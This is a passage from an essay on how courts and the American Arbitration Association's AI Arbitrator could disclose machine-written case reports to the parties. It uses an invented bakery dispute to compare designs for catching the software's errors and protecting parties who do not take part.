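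Delay is a more practical concern, because every disclosed report invites replies, and a party who benefits from delay can object to everything. Whether the court still saves time depends on how often parties object. Suppose a report saves the judge 30 minutes per case, and each objection takes 40 minutes to resolve. If parties object in 30% of 1,000 cases, the court saves 500 hours and spends 200 on objections. It would lose time only if they objected in more than 75% of cases. These figures are also invented, but a court could measure its own during a pilot. It could limit objections to a page and require each to cite the passage that the report left out or got wrong. Lemaire adds that some slowness in a trial is worth keeping because it protects fairness.

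The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure creates work, mostly for the party the report disfavours. The supplier can leave a favourable report alone, but the bakery has to find the fault, explain it and persuade a judge who has already read the report. A company can pay a lawyer, or buy its own software, to compare the report with the file. Someone without a lawyer may not know that "notice" could include an angry email. If the court treats silence as agreement, as American courts can when nobody objects to a magistrate judge's report, disclosure leaves this person worse off than secrecy would, because they lose on the point and also lose the right to complain about it.

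That problem is a reason to change the rules on silence, and only a weak reason to keep the report secret. Secrecy spares the owner the work of correcting the report, but then the same error reaches the judge and nobody can challenge it.

### The oven case under four designs

A court that wants to use a machine-written report could arrange it in at least four ways.

| Design | Who could catch the missing email? | Main drawback |
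| --- | --- | --- |
| Private working note for the judge | Only the judge, by reading the letters | The parties can't correct it |
| Disclosed report, open to correction | The bakery, if it understands what the flag means | Most of the work falls on the disfavoured party |
| Separate summaries, each approved by its own side | The bakery, but only if its own summary should have included the email | Nobody checks the comparison between the two sides |
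| Two opposed reports, one for each side | Probably the software, in the bakery's report | Both reports can share the same blind spot |

A private note suits a judge who reads the file first and then uses the software to look for gaps. It also spares the parties any delay. It is the worst of the four for a judge who starts with the note, because the judge is its only reader and has no particular reason to open page 212.

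If the report were disclosed, the bakery's lawyer would almost certainly catch the error. The supplier's lawyer would see it too but would have little reason to mention it. Whether an owner without a lawyer caught it would depend largely on the wording. A baker would make little of "No written notice under clause 14" but would quickly dispute "the bakery did not complain in writing before 8 March".

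Separate summaries are the most comfortable arrangement for the parties, since each side checks only what it knows best. They also catch misattribution well. If the software wrote that the bakery "accepts that it gave no notice", the bakery would strike it out. But neither side approves the comparison that the software later makes between their positions. The bakery would approve a summary saying that it claims €18,000 for a late oven and that it complained repeatedly, because this is true. The damaging sentence would appear only in the comparison, when the software finds no notice.

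In the opposed design, the software writes the best case for the bakery and the best case for the supplier from the same file. The different instructions also change what it searches for. If asked for anything the bakery wrote to the supplier after 1 March, the software would probably retrieve the email it missed when it searched for "notice". Some evidence suggests that such pairs help readers. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people moved less towards an AI's answer after reading arguments for both sides. But if the scan of page 212 was unreadable, both reports would miss what was on it. Two reports of equal length can also make a hopeless case look evenly balanced, and the judge has twice as much to read.

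The disclosed report seems the best starting point when both sides have lawyers. If one side has no lawyer, a court could add an opposed report for that side, so that finding the email doesn't depend on the owner knowing contract law.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes in the United States, already combines several of these designs in one procedure. It launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and has since added commercial cases. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties agree that the software will make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues.

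The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the steps:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The software summarises them, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
3. The software writes an account of the whole case, with the positions, key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment, and the human arbitrator receives their comments.
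4. The software summarises and analyses the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analyses.
5. The software drafts the award, and the arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it.

The parties first confirm the summaries of their own claims and can then comment on the comparison between the two sides. They never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, which come last.

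The bakery could get its email considered by adding it to the summary of its evidence, or by objecting when the timeline jumped from 1 to 29 March. But the software might then reason that an angry email is not notice because it doesn't mention clause 14, and the bakery would have no opportunity to answer. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, developers trained the first version on the association's own construction awards. If earlier arbitrators usually read notice clauses strictly, the software would probably do so too, in the part of the process the parties can't see.

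Only the human arbitrator can catch an error at that stage. The rules allow five business days between the deadline for the parties' comments and the award, with extensions only in unusual circumstances. They require diligence but don't expressly require the arbitrator to read every document. After the award, a party can ask for corrections of clerical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in later proceedings, so they would have trouble finding out how closely the arbitrator read the draft. The software selects the arbitrator who will review its work, but it chooses from a list the association maintains, and the parties can object.

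The American Arbitration Association has at least improved the order of the steps. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the software drafted the award after the parties made their submissions. Since February 2026, it can do so only after they have also commented.

Its leaders see the early steps as more than a check for errors. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, says the software asks each party "Did I get it right?" and argues that people accept defeat more readily when they feel understood. Judges with heavy caseloads can rarely offer this. The benefit is real, but a party who feels understood at the second step may also accept a wrong result more readily, even though that feeling is no evidence that the analysis at the fourth step was sound.

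*The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 article on the American Arbitration Association's site, also addresses the fear that arbitrators will simply sign the drafts. It expresses the hope that they will be "extra vigilant" because they are part of an important experiment. They may well be vigilant in the first cases, but Vos's doubts about human checking will matter more as confidence in the system grows.

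The association advertises results on speed and cost, but its figures for time are hard to reconcile. Its own page gives a 20–25% reduction, while Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes the association as saying that cases can take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%. The share of drafts that arbitrators change in substance would be a better measure of their control.

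A court could copy the two rounds of comments, but the rest of the procedure is justified by the parties' consent, and people in court usually have no choice about the procedure. Vos sees no reason of principle why competent businesses shouldn't agree to such a procedure, although a loser might still argue that enforcing the award would be against public policy.

### When one side never appears

Disclosure relies on both parties checking the report, each for errors that hurt its own side. Suppose a report contains four errors, two that hurt each side, and each party that takes part corrects 80% of the errors that hurt it.

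| Who takes part | Errors left against the claimant | Errors left against the defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody sees the report | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both parties | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the claimant | 0.4 | 2.0 |

When only the claimant takes part, the total number of errors in the report falls from 4.0 to 2.4, but five times as many of the remaining errors hurt the absent defendant as hurt the claimant. A court that measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement. In debt cases like those in Los Angeles, where very few defendants respond, disclosure would normally have this result.

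Separate summaries don't solve the problem of an absent party either, because that party has nothing to approve, and an empty column looks as if it has no defence. The AI arbitrator partly avoids this problem because it can't hear a case against a defendant who never agreed to the procedure. But if a party agrees and then stops responding, the case goes ahead, and both the software and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties have submitted.

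Opposed reports work better when a party is absent, because the software can write that party's side without its help. This is legally difficult, because if the bakery sues and the supplier never answers, the supplier's report would include a defence, clause 14, that the supplier has not raised. As Lemaire notes, judges sometimes may, and sometimes must, raise points that the parties have missed, but the rules differ between countries and kinds of defence. It is legally safer for the software to check only what the claimant has to prove anyway, as the Los Angeles assistant does.

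No design can recover a document that nobody filed. Suppose the supplier sues for the unpaid price of the oven, and the bakery's owner, who could have set the lost sales against the price, never replies. The supplier files the contract, the invoice and the delivery note, but not the email of 4 March in which the bakery complained. Even if the software summarised that file perfectly and the judge read every page, the judge would not learn of the complaint. To find out, the court would have to ask the supplier, for example with a form that requires claimants to say whether the buyer complained in writing and to attach whatever the buyer sent.
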